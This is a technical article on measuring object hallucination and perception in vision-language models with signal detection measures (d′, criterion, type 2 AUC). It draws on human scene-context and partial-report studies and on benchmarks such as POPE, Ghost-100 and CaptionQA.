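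The criterion also has a simple relation to the prior. If a model combines its prior with the evidence in the best possible way, then

c = −(prior log-odds) ÷ d′

A criterion of −0.77 with a d′ of 1.03 therefore corresponds to prior log-odds of 0.79, or a prior probability of about 69 percent that a fitting object is present. That could be a reasonable estimate for real kitchens. The bias is a problem for the tester because it leads the model to correctly report kettles it hasn't seen.

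### A dispute about human vision

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether a fitting scene helps people see an object or only makes them more willing to report it. In 1982, Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz seemed to show that it helps people see. In their procedure, as Yao (2011) describes it in *The Scene Superiority Effect*, viewers read the name of an object, saw a scene for 150 milliseconds followed by a mask and a marker, and said whether the object had been at the marked place. Viewers' sensitivity (d′) was higher for objects that belonged in the scene.

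The problem was that the false alarm rate combined two kinds of trial. In 70 percent of the trials where the named object was absent, the object fitted the scene ("horse" for a farm), and in the other 30 percent it didn't ("television"). In the invented case above, the false alarm rates are 60 percent for fitting objects and 30 percent for the others, so the combined rate is 51 percent. Using that rate for both kinds of object gives a d′ of 1.26 for the fitting objects and 0.50 for the others, even though the model is equally sensitive to both.

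Hollingworth and Henderson (1998), in *Does consistent scene context facilitate object perception?*, repeated the original procedure and found the same advantage for objects that fit the scene. The advantage disappeared when they controlled for bias, and also when they replaced the yes/no question with a forced choice, in which viewers pick one of the objects offered. In one experiment, where viewers were given the object's name only after the scene, they did better with objects that didn't fit.

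Later experiments reopened the question, which had seemed settled in favour of bias. In *The influence of scene context on object recognition*, Munneke, Brentari and Peelen (2013) flashed photographs for 80 milliseconds with an object pasted into the foreground, and asked people to type the object's name. Twelve people named 77.4 percent of the objects correctly on fitting backgrounds and 56.0 percent on unfitting ones. Some of the difference could have come from colour, since a sandcastle is the same colour as a beach. With grey pictures and objects of similar shape, fourteen people scored 63.0 percent on fitting backgrounds and 49.7 percent on unfitting ones.

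Yao objects to earlier studies of this type because they asked people to name objects, and people can guess names. Munneke and colleagues accepted the answer "priest" but not "person". Someone who made out only a human figure in a church could guess "priest" and be right. Guessing from the scene would fail if the priest were standing on a football field.

Yao used a forced choice between two objects that fit the scene equally well. The idea came from research on reading, in which people tell D from K more accurately at the end of WORD or WORK than in a jumble of letters, even though both letters complete a word. In one of Yao's experiments, a computer or a printer appeared for about 22 milliseconds against an office or city background. Knowing that the scene is an office doesn't help anyone choose between the two objects.

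Yao concludes from four experiments that fitting scenes help recognition, but this experiment is weak support. Among the 18 people in the analysis, sensitivity did not differ significantly between backgrounds when measured by d′. When measured by A′, it was higher for the office, and the difference just reached significance. Some of the office photographs also already contained computers or printers, and one participant reported simply looking for the blue of the computer's screen.

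In a 2020 preprint, *Scene context impairs perception of semantically congruent objects*, Spaak, Peelen and de Lange reported the opposite effect. Viewers looked at a scene for 2.5 seconds, then chose which of two objects of the same kind had been in it. The 194 people in the analysis were 6.2 percentage points less accurate when the object suited its surroundings (a cup in a dishwasher) than when it didn't (a cup on a toilet roll holder). Viewers might guess from the scene that there was a cup, but not which one, so guessing from the scene can't explain the difference. When asked about another object in the scene, they were equally accurate with or without an odd object present.

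Spaak and colleagues suggest that people process unexpected objects more thoroughly. They varied how often the unexpected object was the one that mattered for the task, from 17 to 83 percent of the trials that contained one, and found no sign that people were looking for such objects as a strategy.

Peelen worked on both of the conflicting studies, and both results may be right. Nobody can move their eyes in 80 milliseconds, so the scene may help to identify a half-seen shape, while 2.5 seconds gives people time to look at whatever seems out of place. Researchers haven't settled whether or when a fitting scene improves perception. But it clearly can make people more willing to report fitting objects, so a high hit rate for those objects is poor evidence that people or models see them better.

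### Easy and hard alternatives

How much people seem to see in a glance also depends heavily on which absent things a tester asks about. Qianchen and colleagues showed this with a method they call the massive report paradigm, which collects many judgements about each picture. Fifteen people saw photographs for 133 milliseconds each, followed by masks. After each photograph, they were shown 20 or 21 patches, each a ninth of the size of the picture. They said whether each patch had been part of the picture and rated their confidence from 1 to 4.

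Most of the absent patches came from unrelated photographs. The chance that a viewer rated a patch from the picture above an absent one (the area under the curve) was 0.82. In a similar experiment in *How much can children see and report about their experience* (Watanabe, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2025), it was 0.73 for five- and six-year-olds and 0.91 for adults. Qianchen and colleagues argue that a glance is highly informative because it lets people rule out an enormous number of other pictures. That is a reasonable use of "informative", but someone who noticed only that the picture showed an office could reject a patch of forest without having seen any detail.

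They also included much harder patches. Each scene had two versions, like the girl with headphones or doughnuts described earlier, and a patch could come from the version the viewer hadn't seen. The table shows the area under the curve for telling the object in the picture from its replacement.

| Picture shown | 15 people in the laboratory | 240 people online |
|---|---|---|
| Object fits the scene (headphones) | 0.62 | 0.69 |
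| Object doesn't fit the scene (doughnuts) | 0.55 | 0.56 |

For 66 of the 136 pairs of scenes in the online experiment, people's responses to the two objects did not differ significantly, whichever version they had seen. They did better when the objects were larger and when the background was less cluttered.

The two rows of the table make it possible to estimate how much the gist contributed. Favouring headphones every time, as someone with only the gist would, gives a score above 0.5 in the top row and below 0.5 in the bottom row. Real viewers scored slightly above 0.5 in the bottom row, so they must have registered something about the doughnuts. Under the same bell-curve assumptions as before, an area can be converted to d′:

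d′ = √2 × z(area)

This gives 0.70 for headphones and 0.21 for doughnuts in the online experiment. If gist helps in one case as much as it hurts in the other, local evidence contributes the average of the two, 0.46, and gist contributes half the difference, 0.24. This is a rough estimate, because the scene may also affect how well people see the object. A tester could run the same calculation on a model, using pairs of pictures in which each object is present in one and absent from the other.

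### Object questions for models

In 2023, Li and colleagues introduced POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), the yes/no test that Lan and colleagues later used. Li's team took 500 MSCOCO photographs with more than three annotated objects each and asked six questions about each photograph, three about present objects and three about absent ones.

The test has three versions, which differ in how the absent objects are chosen. The random version picks them at random. The popular version uses the objects that are most common in the whole image collection. The adversarial version uses those that most often appear alongside the objects in the picture, such as a fork for a picture with a dining table. The popular and adversarial versions test whether models also wrongly answer "yes" when asked about the kinds of object they tend to invent in captions.

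They published accuracy and hit rates (which they call recall). Half of the questions concern absent objects, so the false alarm rate follows from these:

false alarms = hits + 100% − 2 × accuracy

The last three columns of the table come from this formula and the ones for d′ and c.

| Model | Absent objects | Accuracy | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | Random | 88.7% | 93.9% | 16.5% | 2.52 | −0.29 |
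| InstructBLIP | Popular | 81.4% | 93.9% | 31.2% | 2.04 | −0.53 |
| InstructBLIP | Adversarial | 74.4% | 93.3% | 44.6% | 1.64 | −0.68 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Random | 77.8% | 82.7% | 27.0% | 1.55 | −0.16 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Popular | 68.3% | 82.4% | 45.8% | 1.04 | −0.41 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Adversarial | 66.6% | 83.3% | 50.1% | 0.96 | −0.48 |
| LLaVA | Random | 54.4% | 99.8% | 90.9% | 1.54 | −2.11 |
| LLaVA | Popular | 52.4% | 99.8% | 94.9% | 1.24 | −2.26 |
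| LLaVA | Adversarial | 50.8% | 99.9% | 98.3% | 0.88 | −2.57 |

These models are long out of date, but their results show that a large gap in accuracy can hide a similar ability to tell present objects from absent ones. On the random version, MiniGPT-4's accuracy was 23 percentage points higher than LLaVA's, yet their d′ values are almost equal. LLaVA scored lower mainly because it answered "yes" to 95 percent of the questions. LLaVA's d′ is less reliable than the others because it missed only three of the 1,500 present objects, and at such extreme rates d′ depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curves.

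Another model, MultiModal-GPT, answered "yes" to every question in the popular and adversarial versions. Because z is infinite at 100 percent, d′ is undefined. Yao uses a standard correction that counts a perfect rate as if half a trial had gone the other way, which gives MultiModal-GPT a d′ of zero.

Li and colleagues' main score, F1, combines the hit rate with the share of "yes" answers that are right. A model that always says "yes" gets 66.7 percent. This undermines one of their arguments for POPE, that its results hardly depend on the wording of the question. LLaVA's F1 stayed between 66.7 and 68.7 percent with four wordings, but a model that nearly always says "yes" will get about that score whatever the wording.

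They also checked whether the answers matched the models' captions. MiniGPT-4 answered "no" for 1,445 objects, only five of which appeared in its captions. It mentioned 1,034 objects in its captions and answered "yes" for 961 of them. So the questions seem to measure the same tendencies as free description, although the answers and captions could agree because both reflect the same prior.

### Hits and false alarms for the same objects

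InstructBLIP's d′ fell from 2.52 with random absent objects to 1.64 with adversarial ones. Only the absent objects changed between versions, so the hit rate stayed about the same while the false alarm rate rose. The formulas always give a lower d′ and a lower c when that happens, so the fall in d′ doesn't show that the model sees fitting objects less well.

This is similar to the problem with the 1982 experiment, because the hits and the false alarms come from different objects. We don't know the hit rate for present objects that fit the scene as strongly as the adversarial lures do. If InstructBLIP detected 99 percent of those objects, its d′ for fitting objects would be about 2.5, almost the same as on the random version, and the extra false alarms would be due to bias.

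The edited photographs in the previous section allow a fairer comparison, because both rates come from the same object in the same scene. For Qwen3-VL-32B, Lan and colleagues found rates of 96 percent before the object was replaced and 35 percent after, which give a d′ of 2.1 and a c of −0.7. Using the model's false alarm rate for POPE's own absent objects instead, about 4 percent, would give a d′ of 3.5 and a c of zero. Imperfect edits may exaggerate the difference, but a model with a nearly perfect score on POPE can still have a strong bias towards objects that fit the scene.

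Errors in the answer key affect lures more than random objects. A fork that an annotator missed is more likely to be on a dining table than on a beach, so some adversarial lures will actually be in the picture. Suppose a model has a hit rate of 90 percent and a false alarm rate of 10 percent, and 5 percent of the lures are really present. The measured false alarm rate will be 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 90 = 14 percent, and d′ will drop from 2.56 to 2.36 even though the model has made no additional mistakes.

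### Insistent wording

POPE's questions are neutral, but people often word their questions as if the thing is there. Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, tested the effect of such wording. Their benchmark, Ghost-100, has 800 synthetic pictures in which what the prompt asks for is missing or unreadable. Some show name badges with blurred or blank text, or clocks without a readable time. Others leave out an object that the scene implies, such as the microphone at a speaker's podium.

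Each picture comes with prompts at five levels of pressure. For a badge, the mildest prompt asks whether the name is clearly visible, and the strongest orders the model to provide the name "without refusal, explanation, or deviation". Jiang and colleagues counted how often nine models with downloadable weights made up a name or a time, or said the absent object was present.

Stronger pressure in the prompt usually increased fabrication. Between the mildest and the strongest prompts, the rate rose from 23.1 to 41.8 percent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 21.4 to 37.6 percent for Qwen3-VL-8B, and from 38.6 to 63.8 percent for DeepSeek-VL-7B. InternVL2.5-8B stayed between 14.1 and 14.6 percent at every level. Gemma-4-E4B rose from 1.5 percent at the mildest level to 13.5 percent at the third, then fell to 0.1 percent at the strongest. These rates combine questions about badges, clocks and objects. Several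 models almost never reported absent objects at any level but often invented names and times.

The prompts differ between levels in task as well as tone, though Jiang and colleagues treat tone as the only difference. For badges and clocks, the mildest prompt asks a yes/no question about visibility, while the others ask for a name or a time. A model that wrongly answers "yes" to the mildest prompt hasn't yet invented a name. For objects, the two strongest prompts tell the model to answer "present" when it is uncertain. A model that obeys has lowered its threshold for that answer as instructed, and it would be unfair to call the answer a fabrication.

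The pictures may also contain some of the supposedly missing objects. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini check whether each picture met its design. Only 78 percent passed in the category where a person's action implies the object, but the main results include all 800 pictures. The checker may have wrongly failed some of them. In one of their examples, a model says at nearly every level that a woman has an earbud in her ear. A tester would want to look at that picture before calling the answer false.

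The larger limitation is that the requested detail is never visible, so there are no hits and nobody can calculate d′. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score. Gemma-4-E4B's 0.1 percent could mean that it resists pressure, or that it stops answering when the prompt becomes aggressive. Using the same five prompts on images with readable badges and podiums with microphones would fix this. If pressure moves a model from 70 percent hits and 30 percent false alarms to 90 and 60 percent, as in the invented case above, it has made the model readier to answer without changing its sensitivity.

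### Why a bias may still be perceptual

*Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, by Witt, Taylor and colleagues, shows that it is a mistake to treat d′ as a measure of what a viewer sees and c as a measure of what the viewer is willing to say. Its main example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer with outward-pointing tails at its ends and shorter with inward-pointing ones. The illusion is perceptual, since the line really does look longer.

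In one simulation, observers had to call lines of 5 and 7 centimetres "short" or "long". By design, their cut-off for "long" stayed at 6 centimetres, and the tails changed only the perceived length of the lines. The tails still shifted c and left d′ unchanged.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose perceived length varies with a standard deviation of 1.2 centimetres. Without tails, the observer calls 80 percent of the long lines and 20 percent of the short lines "long". If outward tails add 0.8 centimetres to the apparent length of both, the rates rise to 93 and 43 percent. An observer who saw the lines correctly but lowered the cut-off for "long" from 6 to 5.2 centimetres would give the same answers. In both cases d′ is 1.67 and c is −0.67.

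The same ambiguity applies to a model that reports kettles in kitchens without them. The kitchen may change how the model encodes a bare stove, so that its internal state resembles the state for a stove with a kettle. Or the model may encode the bare stove correctly and answer "yes" anyway because kitchens usually have kettles. Both cases can produce the same hit and false alarm rates, so telling them apart requires evidence from inside the model.

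A high d′ doesn't prove that a model sees the object either. Suppose a tester collects equal numbers of kitchens with and without kettles, and 80 percent of those with kettles look lived-in, compared with 20 percent of those without. A model that answers "yes" for every lived-in kitchen and "no" for the rest will have a hit rate of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 20 percent. This gives it a d′ of 1.68, even if it never detects a kettle.

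### Building a set of lures

To build a good set of lures, the tester should ask about the same object in matching scenes, such as kettles in kitchens that have them and in kitchens that don't. The two groups should be as similar as possible in style, clutter and camera angle. Editing a kettle into or out of a photograph gives the closest match, but photographs of the same kitchen before and after someone takes the kettle away are better. The kettles should also vary in size, since using only large ones will make a model look more sensitive than it is.

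An absent object used as a lure has to be plausible to the model as well as to the tester. Models differ in what they expect, as Ma and colleagues found with rare scenes. The tester can give the model a short written description, such as "a small kitchen with a stove and a sink", and ask how likely various objects are. An object the model rates as likely makes a good lure. Present and absent objects should have similar ratings, or the comparison will repeat the mistake of 1982. At least one person should then check each picture at full size to confirm that the lure is absent.

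Half of the questions should be about objects that are present. In their laboratory experiment, Qianchen and colleagues took about three quarters of the patches from unrelated pictures, and they suspected that this had made people more likely to reject patches in general. They used equal numbers of the two kinds of patch in their online experiment. A model that gets each question in a new conversation can't adjust to the proportions, but its accuracy still depends on them. If three quarters of the objects were present, a model that always answered "yes" would be 75 percent accurate.

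The set also has to be large. With 100 present and 100 absent objects, the 95 percent range for the invented d′ of 1.03 is about 0.6 to 1.4. With 1,000 of each, it narrows to about 0.9 to 1.2.

Where possible, the tester should add a forced choice between two objects that fit equally well, exactly one of which is in the picture: "Which of these is in the picture, a kettle or a toaster?" If the model doesn't favor either answer, its expected accuracy depends only on d′ and equals the share of the normal curve below d′ ÷ √2. In the invented case, this is 77 percent for both the fitting and the unfitting objects, so the 20-point gap in hits disappears.

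Half of the pictures should contain the kettle and half the toaster, and the tester should ask each question in both orders in case the model is biased towards the first option. If the model scores 95 percent on the kettles and 50 percent on the toasters, it is probably biased towards answering "kettle", which the average score alone would not show. For a harder test, the tester can follow Spaak and colleagues and offer a choice between two different kettles, so that the presence of a kettle doesn't indicate which answer is right.

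A forced choice can't show how often a model invents objects, because one of the options is always right. Testing whether a model will report a kettle on a bare stove still requires showing it a bare stove, asking whether there is a kettle on it, and allowing "no" as an answer.

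## Cueing the report after the image has been shown

A model may detect a kettle in an image even if its caption leaves the kettle out and describes something else. People also leave out things they saw when they describe a scene. Sperling (1960), in *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations*, addressed this by asking viewers to report a randomly chosen part of a display after it had disappeared.

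### Four letters or nine

Sperling showed five people cards of letters, or of letters and digits, for a twentieth of a second. When they had to write down everything they had seen, they got about 4.3 symbols right on average. Putting more symbols on the card or showing it for longer, up to half a second, made little difference. Yet viewers in such experiments tended to insist that they had seen more than they could report.

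For partial report, Sperling used cards with up to three rows of symbols and sounded a high, medium or low tone just as the card disappeared. The pitch indicated which row to write down. With three rows of four symbols, viewers got about three of the four right. They couldn't know which row to expect, so they must have had about three symbols available in each of the other rows too:

symbols available = average right in the cued row × number of rows = 3.03 × 3 = 9.1

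Sperling compared this to a school exam, where a few questions show roughly how much a student knows, as long as the student hasn't seen them in advance.

The surplus faded as the tone came later. With a tone slightly before the card, viewers got 82 percent of the row right, which implies 9.8 symbols out of 12. With a tone one second late, they got 38 percent, or 4.6 symbols, hardly more than in a full report. In another version with two rows, one viewer bet on the top row at the longer delays, and only 4 of that viewer's 30 errors were in it. The cue therefore has to be random, because otherwise a viewer who bets on the right row can appear to have seen the whole card well.

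Viewers can't infer a random consonant from its neighbours. Sperling estimated that lucky guesses added at most about 0.4 symbols to the scores on 12-symbol cards, so a right answer was good evidence that the viewer had seen the symbol. A right answer about a kettle in a kitchen is much weaker evidence, because a model can guess the kettle from the rest of the scene.

### Pseudo-letters and the argument over rich vision

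In *Perceptual illusions in brief visual presentations*, De Gardelle, Sackur and Kouider (2009) used Sperling's procedure but hid pseudo-letters (flipped or rotated letters) among the symbols that viewers didn't have to report. Viewers still felt that they had seen only letters. The researchers concluded that viewers reconstruct letters from letter-like fragments and the expectation of seeing letters. A model could similarly report a kettle after detecting only a handle and a kitchen.

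This result bears on a long dispute about human vision. The philosopher Ned Block, the neuroscientist Victor Lamme and others hold that people consciously see more of such a display than they can report. Kouider, the philosopher Daniel Dennett and others hold that people see in detail only what they attend to, and see the rest as fragments and a general impression. On this view, the feeling of seeing everything is like believing that the refrigerator light is always on because it is on whenever you open the door.

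In *We See More Than We Can Report*, Bronfman, Brezis and colleagues (2014) defend the rich view and raise two objections to the pseudo-letter study. The letters were faint and the display included a mask, so viewers may have had less visual information than Sperling's did. Viewers may also have seen a pseudo-letter briefly and forgotten it before anyone asked.

In their own experiments, Bronfman and colleagues showed people 24 coloured letters for 300 milliseconds. People knew in advance which of the four rows they would have to report a letter from. After reporting it, they judged whether the colours in the other three rows had been varied or similar. Twelve people judged these uncued rows correctly 66 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. In a second experiment, nine people remembered about as many letters with the colour task (3.1) as without it (2.9). Bronfman and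 colleagues argue that nobody could judge the variety of the colours without registering the individual colours, at least briefly.

But a viewer may need very few of the colours. The similar colours were six neighbours on a wheel of 19. Someone who sees the colours of just two uncued letters, and answers "varied" only if they are more than five steps apart, will be right about all the similar displays and 8 in 19 of the varied ones, or 71 percent overall if the two kinds are equally common. A viewer who saw only fragments could therefore score 66 percent. In a third experiment, the six colours were drawn from all around the wheel, which made this shortcut much less useful, and judging the colours again did not impair memory for the letters.

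Phillips (2011), in *Perception and Iconic Memory*, had already criticised inferring rich experience from Sperling's numbers. Adding up the rows requires assuming that a viewer who heard the high tone would have experienced the card the same way after a low one. But later events can change how people perceive earlier ones. A pattern can make people miss a shape that came just before it, sometimes after a gap of several hundred milliseconds, and a sound can make two moving dots seem to bounce off each other. The tone might likewise affect which letters people experience. Phillips doesn't dispute that information about most of the letters remained after the card disappeared, which is the part of Sperling's result that matters for testing models.

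### Why the question can work like the tone

In most vision-language models, the decoder reads its tokens in order. At each layer, a token updates its state with a weighted average of information from other tokens. *Rethinking Causal Mask Attention for Vision-Language Inference* (2025) gives the rule, called a causal mask, as a number added to the score between token i and token j before the scores become weights:

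M(i, j) = 0 if j ≤ i, and −∞ if j > i

An attention score of −∞ becomes a weight of zero, so a token receives no information from the tokens after it. If the image fills positions 1 to 576 and the question starts at 577, the question can't affect the image tokens at any layer. Their representations are the same whether the tester asks about the kettle or the window frame, so the question works as a cue given after the image has been shown, like Sperling's tone.

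This experiment is cleaner than Sperling's in one respect. Phillips's objection doesn't apply to the image tokens, because they would have been the same if a different question had been asked. They also don't fade. But the question can still affect which information the decoder takes from them, and the decoder can still answer from its prior.

A question placed before the image acts as an advance cue. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) translated image tokens into the nearest words in a model's vocabulary. When the question was whether an adult was chasing a child, placing it before the image changed the nearest words for some tokens from "boy" and "running" to "ahead" and "chase".

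Most of the models did worse when an early cue specified what to look for, whereas Sperling's viewers did slightly better with an early tone. The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-8B. NaturalBench and Winoground give credit only when a model gets every item in a related group right.

| Order | NaturalBench | POPE | Winoground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question, image | 27.0% | 87.0% | 22.3% |
| Image, question | 35.1% | 89.1% | 31.8% |
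| Question, image, question | 35.0% | 88.4% | 37.5% |

Four of the five models did worse when the question came before the image. For the fifth, Gemma-3-27B, the order hardly mattered. Gupta and Gandelsman (2026), in *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models*, also found that three open models did better with the image first, by 6 to 26 percentage points. Abhinandan and colleagues trace the problem to the distance between the question and the answer. When hundreds of image tokens separate the two, the model makes little use of the question.

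Simply comparing the two orders therefore doesn't show how much an advance cue helps a model see. The last two rows of the table are a better comparison, because both have a question next to the answer. There, the advance cue made no real difference on NaturalBench or POPE but added 5.7 points on Winoground. Some of that gain may come from reading the question twice, so a tester should also try putting both copies after the image.

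The question stops being an after-the-fact cue in several designs:

- The vision encoder or connector receives the question along with the image, as in InstructBLIP.
- Image and question tokens can draw on each other in both directions, as in Google's PaliGemma. Gemma 3 allows this only among the image tokens, which does no harm.
- The model gets the image again after the question, or crops and enlarges parts of it while working on the answer.
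- An earlier message has already given away the topic.

Testers can check for these in open models, but usually not in commercial ones.

### What captions leave out

Researchers do not appear to have published a direct partial-report study of vision-language models. The closest procedure is in *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision-Language Models* (2026), where a model first processes an array of colours and then gets a text-only question about one location. To check whether the model's answers depend on the cued location, the experimenters swap the colours at two locations. If they do, the swap should shift the answers in opposite directions for those two locations and leave answers about a third unchanged.

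Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CaptionQA*, made a rougher but much larger comparison of full and cued reports. They wrote roughly 33,000 multiple-choice questions about 657 images. Each vision-language model answered the questions from the images, and a separate text-only model then answered them from that model's captions. GPT-5 got about 98 percent right from the images, and the text-only model scored roughly 9 points lower using GPT-5's captions. The drop was 11 points for Qwen3-VL-30B, 16 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 32 for LLaVA-OneVision-7B.

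Increasing the average caption length from 317 to 471 words raised scores by only 0.35 points, so the models left out many details that they could answer questions about, even when they had plenty of room to include them.

These figures don't directly measure how many details a model saw. GPT-5 helped write and check the questions, which probably raised its score, and the text-only model may have misread some captions. The questions also reveal more than Sperling's tone did. "What colour is the kettle?" tells the model that there is a kettle, and "steel" is a good guess in a kitchen.

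### A partial-report test for photographs

A closer equivalent would name a place in the picture without naming what is there.

1. Give the model a photograph of a kitchen, then ask for a detailed caption.
2. Divide the photograph into 12 equal regions and list those that the caption doesn't cover.
3. Choose one of them at random. In a new conversation, give the model the same photograph, then ask what is in that region.
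4. Make a copy of the photograph with something unexpected in the region, such as a shoe, and ask the same question about it.

The new conversation keeps the caption from influencing the answer. *Query-Dependent Use of Generated Descriptions for Reliable Visual Question Answering* (2026) reports that supplying a model's own caption with the image turned many correct answers about details into wrong ones. The tester should describe the region in words, because drawing a box around it would put the cue in the image. The region should also come from the original photograph's caption, because testing only the shoes that a caption had left out would skew the test toward those the model was least likely to have registered.

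Suppose the caption leaves out eight regions, and the model answers correctly for 75 percent of the ordinary items and 40 percent of the unexpected ones. Sperling's multiplication gives 0.75 × 8 = 6 further items available according to the ordinary answers, but only 3.2 according to the unexpected ones. If s is the share of items that the model sees, and g is the chance of guessing an ordinary item that it doesn't see, then

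right on ordinary items = s + (1 − s) × g

right on unexpected items = s

This gives s = 0.40 and g = 0.35 ÷ 0.60 = 0.58. The calculation assumes that the two kinds of item are equally easy to see and the model never guesses a shoe. The value of s is too low if a strong prior makes the model report something else in place of some shoes it did encode, and too high for ordinary items if the shoes stand out, as out-of-place objects did for the viewers in Spaak and colleagues' study.

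A kettle without a spout would be closer to a pseudo-letter than a shoe is, because most of what remains still suggests a kettle. For *MissingBench-Verified*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) removed expected parts from familiar objects and found that ten models often reported those parts as present.

The tester can also ask about one region and then ask whether anything else in the kitchen was unusual. If the model says no, but identifies the shoe when asked about that part of the image in a new conversation, it had enough information to identify the shoe but left it out of the general report. Bronfman and colleagues' second objection is so hard to rule out in humans because viewers can't go back to a display that has faded, whereas a model can be run again on the same image tokens.

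Omissions of this kind do occur. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) tested four models on medical images containing an object that didn't belong there. All four mentioned the object less often when asked to count pairs of ribs than when asked to describe everything they saw. But the second instruction included the phrase "anything unexpected or artificial", which may have encouraged the models to report odd objects in general. Repeating that instruction with scans that contain no such object would show how often the models invent one.

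### Failures of the task

A model that has encoded a detail can still give a wrong answer about its region if it can't do what the question requires.

In *Can Vision Replace Text in Working Memory?*, Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave models a series of grids with an X in one cell. For each grid, the model had to say whether the X was in the same place as one, two or three grids earlier (an n-back task). Sensitivity (d′) was lower for grids given as images than for grids typed as text. With images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's d′ was close to zero for two and three grids back.

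The earlier grids were still in the conversation, so the model hadn't lost access to them. Legibility doesn't explain the result either, because when shown a single grid, the model named the right cell for 77 to 82 percent of the images, compared with 54 to 70 percent of the typed grids. The model seems to have compared each grid with the one immediately before it, whichever grid the instructions specified, since that comparison best fitted its probabilities. The models tested were open and had at most 32 billion parameters, but a tester should still limit a partial-report question to one region of one image.

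*Do vision-language models search like humans?* (Wick, 2026) tests newer models, using the number of reasoning tokens, the units of text a model generates before answering, as a substitute for reaction time. In a search for a red T among red Ls and black Ts, GPT-5.5 used about 5 more tokens per added letter when the target was present and 3 when it was absent. People take about 9 milliseconds more per added letter when the target is present and 26 when it is absent. Wick concludes that the models reverse the human pattern, but GPT-5.5 followed that pattern when all the letters were black, using 3.8 more tokens per added letter when the target was present and 12.5 when it was absent.

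Claude Opus 4.8 usually answered with almost no reasoning. When asked whether displays of only vertical bars contained a tilted one, it was right in 51 of 100 cases, no better than chance. GPT-5.5 got all 100 right, using a median of 241 reasoning tokens. Allowing reasoning can therefore change what a test shows about the information available to a model, so testers should report whether they allowed it.

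In *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*, Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025) found that models were least accurate on the problems that took people longest. The correlation between human time and model accuracy was −0.73 for finding the odd shape out, −0.97 for counting and −0.88 for recognising rotated letters. Those models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models count better, at least in simple displays. In Wick's tests, GPT-5.5 counted one to four Ts among Ls correctly 99 percent of the time.

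Budny and colleagues also tested OpenAI's o3 with tools for cropping and rotating images. It counted separate shapes perfectly and recognised almost all the rotated letters, but the tools didn't help it count overlapping shapes. Each crop gives the model new image tokens after it has read the question. A good score with these tools therefore shows that the model can find a detail when asked, but not that it had encoded the detail when it wrote the caption. A partial-report test has to be run without them.

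## Using the model's confidence and its claims to have looked again

A model might be less confident in a kettle it guesses than in one it sees. Hirschhorn and Mudrik found that people are slightly less confident in insertions than in items that are really there. If models behave the same way, a tester could pick out the likely guesses in a caption without editing the picture.

### How well confidence separates right from wrong

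Psychologists call an answer about the world ("there is a kettle") a type 1 judgement, and a judgement about that answer ("I'm 80 percent sure") a type 2 judgement. The type 2 area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Confidence assigned at random would score 0.5 on average, and a score of 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

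Suppose a model answers six questions. Its four right answers have confidences of 90, 90, 80 and 60 percent, and its two wrong answers have confidences of 80 and 50 percent. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives eight pairs. A pair scores 1 if the right answer has the higher confidence, 0.5 if the two are tied, and 0 if the right answer has the lower confidence. The four pairs that include the wrong answer at 80 percent score 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, and the four that include the one at 50 percent score 1 each. The total is 6.5, so the area under the ROC curve is 6.5 ÷ 8, or about 0.81.

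Calibration is a different property. A model is well calibrated if its answers at 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time, and likewise at other confidence levels. The usual score, expected calibration error, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. If the model had given all six answers a confidence of 67 percent, it would be almost perfectly calibrated, but its area would be 0.5 and its confidence would not help find the errors. Its area would be 1 if it had given 30 percent to every right answer and 20 percent to every wrong one, even though its calibration would be very poor.

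The type 2 area also depends on how easy the questions are. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier for d′, an unbiased observer who makes perfect use of the evidence has an area of about 0.66 when d′ is 1 and 0.80 when d′ is 2. Testers should therefore compare models at similar accuracy.

A more serious problem is that true guesses count as right answers. A model that never looks at the stove or the counter could report a kettle in 100 kitchens with 90 percent confidence and be right about 90 of them. It could report a toaster in another 100 with 50 percent confidence and be right about 50. This model would be perfectly calibrated and have a type 2 area of 0.74. Its confidence would be informative because it is higher for the kind of guess that is more often right.

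### Stated confidence and token probability

The simplest signal is the number a model gives when asked how sure it is. A tester with access to the model's probabilities can instead use the probability it gave to the words of its answer. Ferdous (2026) compared the two in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, using multiple-choice questions about photographs of food. The table shows the results for Qwen2-VL-2B, a very small model, with 100 photographs per row.

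| Photographs | Right answers | Area, stated confidence | Area, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99% | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Strong motion blur | 93% | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Very low resolution | 92% | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Strong glare | 87% | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Very dark | 22% | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The model stated an average confidence of 87 to 90 percent in every condition, including the dark photographs, where it did no better than chance. Token probability was much more useful until the photographs became very dark. The first row is weak evidence because the model got only one of 100 photographs wrong, so the area depends on that one answer. The rows for blur, resolution and glare have 7 to 13 errors each and support the same conclusion. Token probability hardly fell in the dark photographs either, although the model could see almost nothing in them.

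Token probability doesn't always work this well. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, tested six models and found areas from 0.54 to 0.85 on POPE, and from 0.48 to 0.67 on a benchmark of visually similar pictures. Zhang also gives six examples in which three models all answered wrongly with a probability above 0.99, and their probabilities barely changed when Zhang blurred the part of the picture the question was about. The size of that change didn't detect errors well in general either, with areas mostly between 0.45 and 0.60. Blurring an object can leave its outline visible, and a right answer may not change any more than a wrong one does.

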